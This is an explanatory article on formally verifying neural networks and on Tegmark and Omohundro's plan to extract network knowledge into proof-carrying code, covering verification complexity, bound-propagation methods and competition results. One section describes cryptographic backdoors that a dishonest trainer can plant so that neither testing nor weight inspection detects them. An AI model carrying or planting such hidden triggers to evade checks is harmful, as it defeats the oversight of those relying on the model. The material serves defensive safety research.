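# Safety proofs for large neural networks, and the extraction of their knowledge into verifiable software

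## What is the proposal, and what would a safety proof prove?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property on every input it may receive. Engineers apply it to chip designs, operating-system kernels and other software whose failure would have serious consequences. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have also proved useful properties of small neural networks, the trained systems behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. The most capable networks are many orders of magnitude larger. One response is to move what a large network has learned into ordinary program code and prove things about the code instead. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes this idea the core of a plan for controlling AI systems that are more capable than people.

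### Networks, specifications and proofs

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It does this in layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds one more constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then computes ReLU(Ax + b), where x is the list of inputs, the table A holds the weights, and b holds the added constants. Training finds the weights without anyone writing down the rules the network ends up following. An algorithm measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces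 the error, and repeats this many times.

Large language models use a design called the transformer, which turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. It then passes the vectors through alternating layers of two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers much like the one just described work on each position separately. The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next word or fragment.

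The smallest example in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) is a network that computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Suppose someone wants to be sure that its output never exceeds 3 when x is between −1 and 1. A tester could try −1, 0 and 1, which give 0, 1 and 3, and then a million values in between. Even if every output is at most 3, these tests don't rule out a larger output at a value the tester skipped. A two-line proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If x is at most 1, then 2x + 1 is at most 3, and replacing a negative number with zero cannot raise it above 3.

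For a real network, the statement to prove is a specification. It has a precondition, which picks out the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the outputs. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) calls these the *input specification* and *output specification*. The property researchers have studied most is local robustness. Albarghouthi's example starts with a picture of a handwritten digit, made of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The network must give the same answer for every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1. Even if pixels are limited to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, each pixel has at least 26 levels within 0.1 of its original value, so the precondition covers more than 10^1,100 pictures. Testing can check only a tiny fraction of these, though a single picture that changes the answer is a counterexample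 and refutes the property.

Albarghouthi acknowledges that such statements leave a lot out. For a sorting routine or a cipher, one can define the right answer mathematically and prove that the code always produces it. Nobody can write such a definition for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for these tasks, so one can only prove selected properties. One of Albarghouthi's examples comes from a network that steers aircraft away from collisions, which Guy Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The property is that if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, while one's own is fast, the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. Even if this property holds, the aircraft might turn, because another manoeuvre could score lower. He is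 among those who think that specification is harder than verification.

The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier. It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *Fast and Complete* (2020) shows why a verifier may in practice be sound but incomplete. Most of the properties in the literature reduce to the claim that some number f(x), which the network computes, is at least zero for every allowed x. Finding the exact minimum of f is in general an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow. It is far easier to find a lower bound, a number that is certain to be at or below the minimum, and a lower bound of zero or more proves the property. But if the true minimum is 0.2 and the calculated bound is −0.5, the property is true and a verifier that relies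 on the bound alone fails to prove it, so that verifier is incomplete even though it is sound.

A proof about a large system will be too long for people to read, so confidence in it depends largely on the proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one can take an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the checker for the proof language Metamath, which is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A much harder test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, and it was about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Lean proofs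 are checked by a small kernel, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Lean community certified the proof within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician James Maynard said in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it.

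People still had to check that the 17 million lines proved the right thing. A week earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College had published four questions for such cases, which Xataka set out in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*: whether the statement is the right one, whether the files compile, whether they prove exactly that statement, and whether they exploit a flaw in Lean. The first question was easy here because Lean's shared mathematical library already contained a one-line definition of the hypothesis, which Alpöge had not written. There is no such definition for "this AI system does no serious harm". A safety proof would establish only what its specification states about a mathematical description of the system. Anyone who relies on it has to trust the specification and the checker. The idea is attractive when an AI writes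 the proof because nobody has to trust the proof's author.

### The plan of 2023

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of the organisation Beneficial AI Research, begin by arguing that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, and that an adversary cleverer than the testers will look where they did not. They also argue from logic that every true safety property of a finite machine has a proof, though this does not establish how long that proof would be.

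Their path has three steps. First, AI systems discover algorithms and knowledge. Second, AI implements these as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Third, a worldwide industry standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to check each program's proof and run only code that passes, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. A GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI runs, would not execute a program without a valid proof. The two would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

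People control the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out. AI may write the code and the proof, but never the checker. In 2023, the code and the proof were the hard parts. Programmers had produced seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs of its properties, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort", and the plan requires a lot of such work, done quickly. They propose starting with properties that are easy to state, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and do not claim to know how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

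They claim that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, and they label this claim controversial. The inner workings of language models, they write, look "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They argue that replacing the network need not sacrifice its abilities, because those abilities don't depend on its being a network. A network is good at learning because its output varies smoothly with its weights, so calculus gives a direction of improvement at every step. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guide, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. The network's advantage ends when training does. A finished network is one massively parallel calculation among many possible ones, and in their view conventional software that does the same job should run about as fast, perhaps faster.

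This argument's claim about learning is hard to dispute, but its claim about execution is a conjecture, and Tegmark and Omohundro offer slim evidence for it. They point out that older methods beat networks at basic tasks such as interpolation in a few dimensions, but these tasks are far simpler than conversation or translation. It also matters what "conventional software" means. Anyone can copy a network's weights into a Python file and add some loops to do the multiplications, but proving things about that code is exactly as hard as proving them about the network. A useful translation has to find structure that the list of weights does not display. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on such structure when they observe that large human-written programs consist of many small functions, which a prover can handle separately. Whether what a language model has learned divides up in that way is an empirical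 question that they could not settle in 2023.

### Two routes from network to code

In the first of the two proposed routes, the model writes the code itself, as language models already do for programmers, and eventually the proofs too. Human brains are also black boxes, yet physicists managed to express how objects fall in symbols that others could learn and program. The proposal acknowledges that a machine might need roughly human-level general intelligence before it could turn its own knowledge into code, since humans are the only animals that do this well. It also notes that some researchers think it would be too late by then for the safety measure to help.

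The second route gives the job to another AI that has full access to the trained network's weights. This automates mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network runs from its weights and activations. Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every weight and record every unit's activity. Johannes Mayer's *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (2023), which summarises a talk by Tegmark, describes an "AI learner" that trains the network and an "AI neuroscientist" that extracts the algorithm as a program people can read.

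Tegmark had a small demonstration by the end of that year. His talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023) described work with Ziming Liu in which they trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated method turned the network into Python, and a proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The example shows the whole process working once, on about as favourable a case as one could choose, because addition has an exact definition to prove the program against. In the same talk, Tegmark predicted that the great majority of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, and only a small part store algorithms. If so, one could move the facts into a database and confine the proofs to the algorithms.

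### McCluskey's doubt and Tegmark's conjecture

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reviewed the plan in October 2023 and viewed it more favourably than he had expected. He could imagine that a network's knowledge might be transferred to more traditional software, and that this might make proofs possible. But he doubted that proofs would be tractable for anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, though he called this an intuition and said he had no strong argument for it. He also asked how a developer could train a new network on hardware that runs only proved software. He still thought the attempt worthwhile, and gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it.

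Models have since far exceeded the level he named. One of them, a version of Claude, worked with Alpöge on the Riemann Hypothesis and, by Alpöge's account, "far outpaced" him near the end. More capable systems are presumably harder to reason about, which supports McCluskey's doubt, but they might also find the proof, which weakens it. Length is also a weaker objection than it looked in 2023, because seventeen million lines turned out to be no obstacle to checking. However, a property of a trained network concerns billions of particular numbers that no theory predicts, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis concerns an object that mathematicians can define in a line.

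Tegmark has restated the plan around the first route. In a second talk called *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he proposed to stop assuming that the most powerful future networks will be deployed. Developers would use them to learn, then have them "vericode". This is his word for an AI writing a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a human's specification, and he reported success rates between 27% and 82%, depending on the programming language. Tegmark said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code the method and then verify the code, rather than have him steer the rocket. The abstract of Tegmark's talk *Neural network interpretability* (2026) describes AI systems that "self-export" their algorithms and knowledge into formally verified code, much as a person can.

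In the 2025 talk, he conjectured that the extractable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence, which would make this work for very capable systems. He gave no measurements, only the comparison that "Cats can't code," whereas people can put a modest fraction of what they know into a programming language. If he is right, the most powerful networks would be the easiest to replace, the reverse of the worry about the first route. But the amount of knowledge left behind could grow even as the extractable fraction rises. Suppose a tenth of a network's knowledge can be extracted, and its successor has ten times as much knowledge, of which three tenths can be extracted. The amount left behind has then grown almost eightfold. The comparison with people also raises a difficulty, since the skills they are worst at writing down, such as recognising a face, are the ones for which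 engineers turned to neural networks in the first place.

### The network or its replacement

McCluskey's doubt and Tegmark's conjecture concern two different tasks. One is to prove something about the network itself. Such a proof covers the system that actually runs, but it is hard to produce because the network is large and disordered. The other is to prove something about a program that replaces the network. That proof holds even if the program matches the network poorly, though the program will then do the job less well.

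That independence lasts only as long as the network stays switched off. If a company extracts a program, proves it safe, and keeps running the network because the network performs better, the proof doesn't cover the system in use. To extend the proof to the network, someone would have to prove that the network and the program behave alike on every input that matters, or at least that they never differ in a way the specification forbids. Albarghouthi writes out the strict version of that property, in which two systems classify all inputs identically, and judges it highly unlikely to hold in practice even between two networks trained for the same task. Proving it would also require proving something about the network, which is the problem the extraction was meant to avoid.

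## Why do proofs about a network get harder as it grows?

Tegmark and Omohundro support their demand for safety proofs with Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his better-known incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that any statement true in every mathematical structure satisfying a given set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has only a finite number of states, and they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable and malicious AI may well find.

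For a finite machine the inference is correct, and it doesn't depend on Gödel. If a chatbot accepts prompts up to some fixed length, always stops, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, someone could in principle run it on every possible prompt and write down every step. The record would prove the chatbot safe if no answer broke the rule, and would otherwise contain a counterexample. A proof or a counterexample must therefore exist, but the record would be impossibly long. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. There are then 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had checked a trillion trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they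 would have checked fewer than 10^122.

The theorem implies that a violation must exist if there is no proof, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show that there is none. The theorem also puts no limit on a proof's length, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to make the search manageable by splitting proofs into parts. If a proof of 100 binary symbols divides into two independent halves, the search covers about 2^50 + 2^50 candidates, or 2 × 10^15, instead of 2^100, or 10^30. Code made of small functions divides readily in this way, but a network's layers have no obvious divisions, because each unit typically takes input from every unit in the layer before.

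*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only send prompts and read answers must, in the worst case, try every prompt. A network might misbehave on exactly one prompt, and until the verifier tries it, every answer it receives could have come from a safe network. Any shorter proof therefore has to use the network's weights.

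### What the verifier has to decide

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the standard formulation. The network computes a function f, the precondition picks out a set X of allowed inputs, and the postcondition is a property ψ of the outputs. The claim to prove is

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true.

In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false, and the claim holds if none exists. For local robustness, X contains every input within distance ε of a given input, and ψ is the statement that the correct label still has the highest score.

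When the inputs are real numbers, X is infinite and nobody can list its members even in principle. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that an algorithm can still settle the question for ReLU networks. It writes each unit as a logical formula: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z, where z is the number that reaches the unit and y is its output. Joining the formulas for all the units to the specification gives one long statement that uses only addition, multiplication by constants, comparison and logical connectives. Logicians have known for decades how to decide whether any statement of this kind is true. For ReLU networks, too, the only difficulty is how much computation the decision takes.

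### On, off and NP-complete

The "either … or" in Bollig's formula makes proofs hard. A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can then determine whether any input that produces this pattern of states breaks the specification. But n units have 2^n patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, which have 300 ReLU units each and so about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

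Katz and colleagues gave strong evidence that no method can avoid going through the patterns in every case. They argued that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists.

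Their argument starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, called 3-SAT, and turns each instance of it into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example that amounts to

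(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not a" as 1 − a, and "a or b or c" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1. It then adds the results for the three clauses. The sum is 3 exactly when every clause is true, for example when B and C are true and the other two variables are false. Anyone who could quickly decide whether such a network's output can reach 3 could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

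This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts every number in between. If every input is ½, each clause comes out as 1, and the network reaches its maximum whether or not the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues added units to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange found that these units don't exclude them, and replaced them with units that compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the proof that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed to check a solution by running the network on an input that breaks the specification, but they hadn't shown that such an input can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead check the pattern of on and off states, using linear programming. The theorem still holds, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with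 a single hidden layer and a single output. A separate construction shows that it is also NP-hard when weights and constants are limited to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

NP-completeness guarantees a short certificate for a violation, but not for safety. If every true property of a ReLU network had a quickly checkable proof whose length stayed within some fixed power of the network's size, then NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems for which a "no" has a short certificate. Most complexity theorists expect that the two classes differ. If they are right, some true safety properties have no proof of manageable length in any system whose proofs a computer can check quickly. This matters for the completeness argument because a fast proof checker is little help when even the shortest proof is extremely long.

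### What the worst case means for a trained network

These results apply to ReLU networks in general and don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The networks in the reduction encode logic puzzles, whereas training might produce networks that are less tightly constrained. Katz and colleagues did prove several properties of their 300-unit networks, whereas earlier dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Their algorithm, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It searches for a counterexample while temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. They found that the search could ignore many of the units.

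The difficulty of a proof depends on how many units could be either on or off, given the allowed inputs. Sälzer and Lange prove that if there is a fixed limit on the number of such units, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many other operations the network performs. A small set of inputs has a similar effect. If 290 of 300 units stay in one state throughout the set, only 2^10 = 1,024 on/off patterns remain. Enlarging the set of inputs leaves more units that could be in either state, and so does enlarging the network, unless the added units each stay in one state.

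Suppose a network has ten million units, a plausible order of magnitude for a large language model, and the specification's precondition determines whether 99.99% of them are on or off. The remaining thousand still have about 10^301 possible on/off patterns. Most modern language models also use smooth curves in place of ReLU, so their units have no clean on and off states. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that researchers have not yet classified exactly how hard verification is for such functions.

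### Intervals and how they lose information

The dominant practical method, bound propagation, doesn't begin with patterns at all. It computes limits on each layer's values from limits on the previous layer's. The simplest version uses intervals. If a layer computes y = Wx + b, and each entry of x lies between the matching entries of l and u, then y lies between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

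where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ does the same for the negative weights. To get the smallest possible output, the formula pairs positive weights with the smallest inputs and negative weights with the largest. ReLU is then easy to handle by applying it to both ends of the interval. The two-line proof about max(0, 2x + 1) was an interval calculation of this kind, and its limit of 3 was exactly right. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network a few times.

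The intervals become too wide when quantities depend on each other. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x1 and x2 both lie in [−1, 1], one layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, and the next computes z = y1 + y2. Since x2 cancels, z is 2x1 and its true range is [−2, 2]. The interval method correctly finds that y1 and y2 each lie in [−2, 2], and then adds these ranges to get [−4, 4]. But y1 reaches 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, which makes y2 0. The extra width comes from combinations of y1 and y2 that no input can produce.

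Suppose a network repeats this sum-and-difference step twenty times. Every two steps multiply each input by exactly 2, so the true output range is [−1,024, 1,024]. The computed interval doubles at every step and reaches [−1,048,576, 1,048,576], which is 1,024 times too wide. A specification that required the output to stay below 2,000 would be true, but the interval method would fail to prove it. In general, intervals can grow by a constant factor with each layer even when the real values grow more slowly or not at all, and doubling the depth then squares the factor by which the interval is too wide.

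### Sloping lines in place of boxes

A method called CROWN keeps track of the dependence on the original inputs. It bounds each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower one runs through the origin. CROWN starts at the network's output and works backwards, substituting whichever line keeps the bound valid, until it has a linear function of the network's inputs that is guaranteed to lie below (or above) the true output. Finding the minimum of a linear function over a box takes one line of arithmetic, since each input simply goes to whichever end makes the result smaller. In the example above, CROWN arrives at z = 2x1 and the exact range.

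The choice of the slope λ can decide whether a proof succeeds. A network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is never negative. If x lies in [−1, 1] and CROWN uses λ = 1 for the first unit and λ = 0 for the second, its lower bound for the sum is x, whose minimum is −1. If it uses the same λ for both, the two terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts each unit's slope by gradient ascent to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier stays sound even if the optimisation finds poor slopes.

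Some gaps remain no matter which slopes are chosen. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x), and one is subtracted from the other. The result is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1] the best lower bound from the lines is −½, because the method bounds the first unit from below and the second from above as though they were unrelated. The verifier can close this gap with branch and bound, which considers x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. Both units output x in the first case and 0 in the second, so the difference is exactly 0 in both cases.

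A complete verifier picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into its "on" and "off" cases, and computes new bounds for each. It closes every case whose bound is good enough and splits the rest again, for as long as necessary. A further version, β-CROWN, includes the conditions created by the splits in the bound calculation, so it needs no separate linear program for each case, and graphics processors can handle thousands of cases at once. In the worst case, the verifier still has to go through exponentially many cases. Good bounds help by closing a case early, along with every on/off pattern it contains.

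Depth also makes the sloping lines less accurate. For an undecided unit whose input ranges from −u to u, the upper line is at u/2 when z = 0, where the true value is 0. The possible error is therefore proportional to the width of the range. Errors in early layers widen the ranges that later layers receive, which leaves more units undecided and increases the gap at each of them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin incidentally measured how sensitive the method is to poor ranges inside a network. They divided the work between two processors and, to reduce communication, used plain intervals for some of the intermediate ranges. They then compared the final bounds with those of ordinary CROWN on digit-recognition networks with layers of 256 units. With two layers, where no such substitution was needed, the bounds agreed to seven decimal places. With four layers they were off by up to 5.6, and with six by up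 to 792. All the bounds were still sound, but bounds that are off by several hundred are very unlikely to prove anything useful.

### Attention and words

Transformers add operations that are harder to enclose than ReLU. In an attention layer, the output at position n is

h = Σ v_i · exp(q · k_i) / Σ exp(q · k_i),

where both sums run over the positions up to n. The vector q, called the query, comes from the current position, and each earlier position has a key k_i and a value v_i. The products q · k_i are scores for how relevant each position is. The exponentials and the division, together called softmax, turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

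Each part of this formula can loosen the bounds. The score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If q and k were both equal to a number x in [−1, 1], their product x² would lie in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. The exponential magnifies uncertainty in the score. If the verifier can only establish that a score lies between −5 and 5, its exponential could be anything from 0.007 to 148, a factor of about 22,000. With two positions and scores in that range, either weight could be almost 0 or almost 1. If both values v_i are 1, the output is exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the two weights separately ignores this constraint and can only place the output between about 0 and 2. Verifiers can use sloping lines for products, exponentials and divisions too, which gives tighter bounds than intervals, but each operation still adds a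 gap, and a large model has dozens of such layers.

The inputs to a language model make proofs even harder. Robustness proofs for images usually cover a tiny region around one picture, but replacing a word swaps its whole vector for a different one. A box that contains the vectors of all 100,000 tokens is therefore already wide when it enters the first layer.

Another approach is to train the network so that its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, and to derive guarantees from that limit. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this works poorly for transformers because the limit applies to distances between vectors, whereas the property to be proved usually concerns strings of words. The limits for each layer also multiply, so twenty layers with a limit of 2 each give an overall limit of about a million. Tighter limits prevent attention from focusing sharply on one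 position, which models need to do to run anything resembling an algorithm. They conclude that practical verification requires working with sets of inputs that have a compact symbolic description, such as a grammar, rather than all strings up to some length.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Networks produced by ordinary training may still be easier to prove things about than the worst case, but there is less reason to hope so if the person who trained the network is an adversary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier that seems to work normally but contains a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering an input.

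One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any model. It relies on digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The holder of a private key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature, and behaves like the original if it doesn't. A tester who sends inputs and reads the answers would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. Someone who can read the model's code would notice the signature check, so this construction defeats only testing from outside.

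Another construction also hides the tampering from a tester who can inspect the model, but it applies to a narrower class of models, those that learn over random features. The trainer of such a model draws the first stage of the calculation at random and fits only what comes after. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the trainer can use the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even with the architecture, weights and training data, the tester has no efficient way to distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

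Suppose an efficient and sound verifier checks whether small changes to an input can alter a model's answer. For one of these backdoored models they can, so the verifier must not return "proved". If it returned "proved" for more than a negligible fraction of honestly trained models of the same kind, it would be an efficient test for distinguishing them from the backdoored ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues rule out. The verifier must therefore fail to prove robustness for nearly all of the honestly trained models, including any that are robust.

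The result has limits. Nobody has extended the construction that survives full inspection to a large language model in which training adjusts every layer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes cryptographic backdoors from the more familiar kind, which attackers plant by slipping doctored examples into the training data. The impossibility also applies only to a verifier that has just the finished model and its training data. An honest trainer knows more and could, for example, show that the random numbers came from a public source that nobody could manipulate.

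Tegmark and Omohundro's plan uses this difference. Since every program must carry its own proof, their hardware would never have to determine whether an arbitrary network is safe. But honest developers would have to give up any network they cannot prove safe, even if it is safe.

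## How large a network can be verified today?

The limits of current verifiers determine how many networks developers would have to give up under that plan. The best public record of those limits is VNN-COMP, a competition that researchers have held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, each with at most one graphics processor (GPU). Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

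### From 100 parameters to 138 million

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that eight teams entered and seven finished. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, or sets of related instances, and an extended track had nine more, which fewer than half the teams had voted to include. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the adjustable slopes and the branch and bound described in the previous section. It settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%, by proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082.

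That percentage depends heavily on which instances people submitted, so the results for individual benchmarks are more informative. Two fifths of the instances came from a single benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The researchers who propose a benchmark also choose its networks, inputs and time limits, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. For several image benchmarks, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which makes the remaining ones harder than average.

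| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Time limit per instance | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
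| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | at most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance for the largest network in the competition, but failed on three in eight for vision transformers about 1,800 times smaller. The VGG-16 specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them, and there are only 18. The transformer specifications let every number in the image vary, though by no more than one brightness step out of 255.

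These transformers are also the best evidence on how well verifiers handle the architecture behind language models. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and by replacing the standard layer normalisation with a simpler operation. The transformers classify about 60% of images correctly in a task with ten categories.

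*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger field of entrants. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. VGG-16, which entered the competition in 2022, is still the largest network whose size the organisers list. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, which shows that AI can now help people write a competitive verifier quickly. Vibecheck uses the same family of methods as the winner and scored nearly the same, which suggests that programming effort is no longer the main limit.

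### Collision avoidance in under two minutes

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, have specifications that are useful to an engineer. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and returns scores for five manoeuvres. Because the inputs are physical quantities, people can write the specifications in terms of the flight situation. One property requires that the network not choose "do nothing" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property applies to a range of positions and speeds, whereas a robustness property covers only inputs close to one recorded example.

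The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 instances. The original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances within 116 seconds each. All three found that the property held in the same 139 instances and failed in the other 47. A counterexample is a specific encounter in which the network departs from the specification, though not necessarily one that leads to a collision. Engineers can examine it to see whether the network or the specification is at fault.

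Better algorithms and faster hardware have cut the time for the hardest of these proofs from days to under two minutes, but the networks are the same ones as in 2017.

### What makes an instance hard

In the competition too, the number of undecided units predicts difficulty better than the number of parameters. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University isolate its effect in a benchmark called Relusplitter. They take an existing instance and alter the network so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided units. To see how that is possible, suppose a unit is always on and passes along a number z between 2 and 4. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so the expression

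3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

also equals z. Someone who puts it in place of the original unit leaves the output unchanged, but each of the two new units could be on or off. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the Relusplitter instances and the next best tool 35%, although the networks have at most 625,000 parameters and the altered ones came with three times the usual time limit.

A fairly large network can be manageable to verify if the specification is narrow. The MetaRoom benchmark covers object recognition by robots with moving cameras, using networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances, but the specifications cover only camera movements on the order of 0.01 millimetres or rotations on the order of 0.00025 degrees.

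Most of the effort goes into proofs rather than counterexamples. For the 2026 round, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without using branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. Branch and bound accounts for much of the difference in proofs, although only the winner had a GPU.

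Splitting into cases can solve more problems than the NP-completeness result might suggest. One benchmark converts 100 random 3-SAT problems, each with up to 100 variables, into networks, using much the same construction as that result's proof. Three tools solved all 100 in 2025. A hundred variables have about 10^30 possible assignments, so the tools must have ruled out nearly all of them in large groups.

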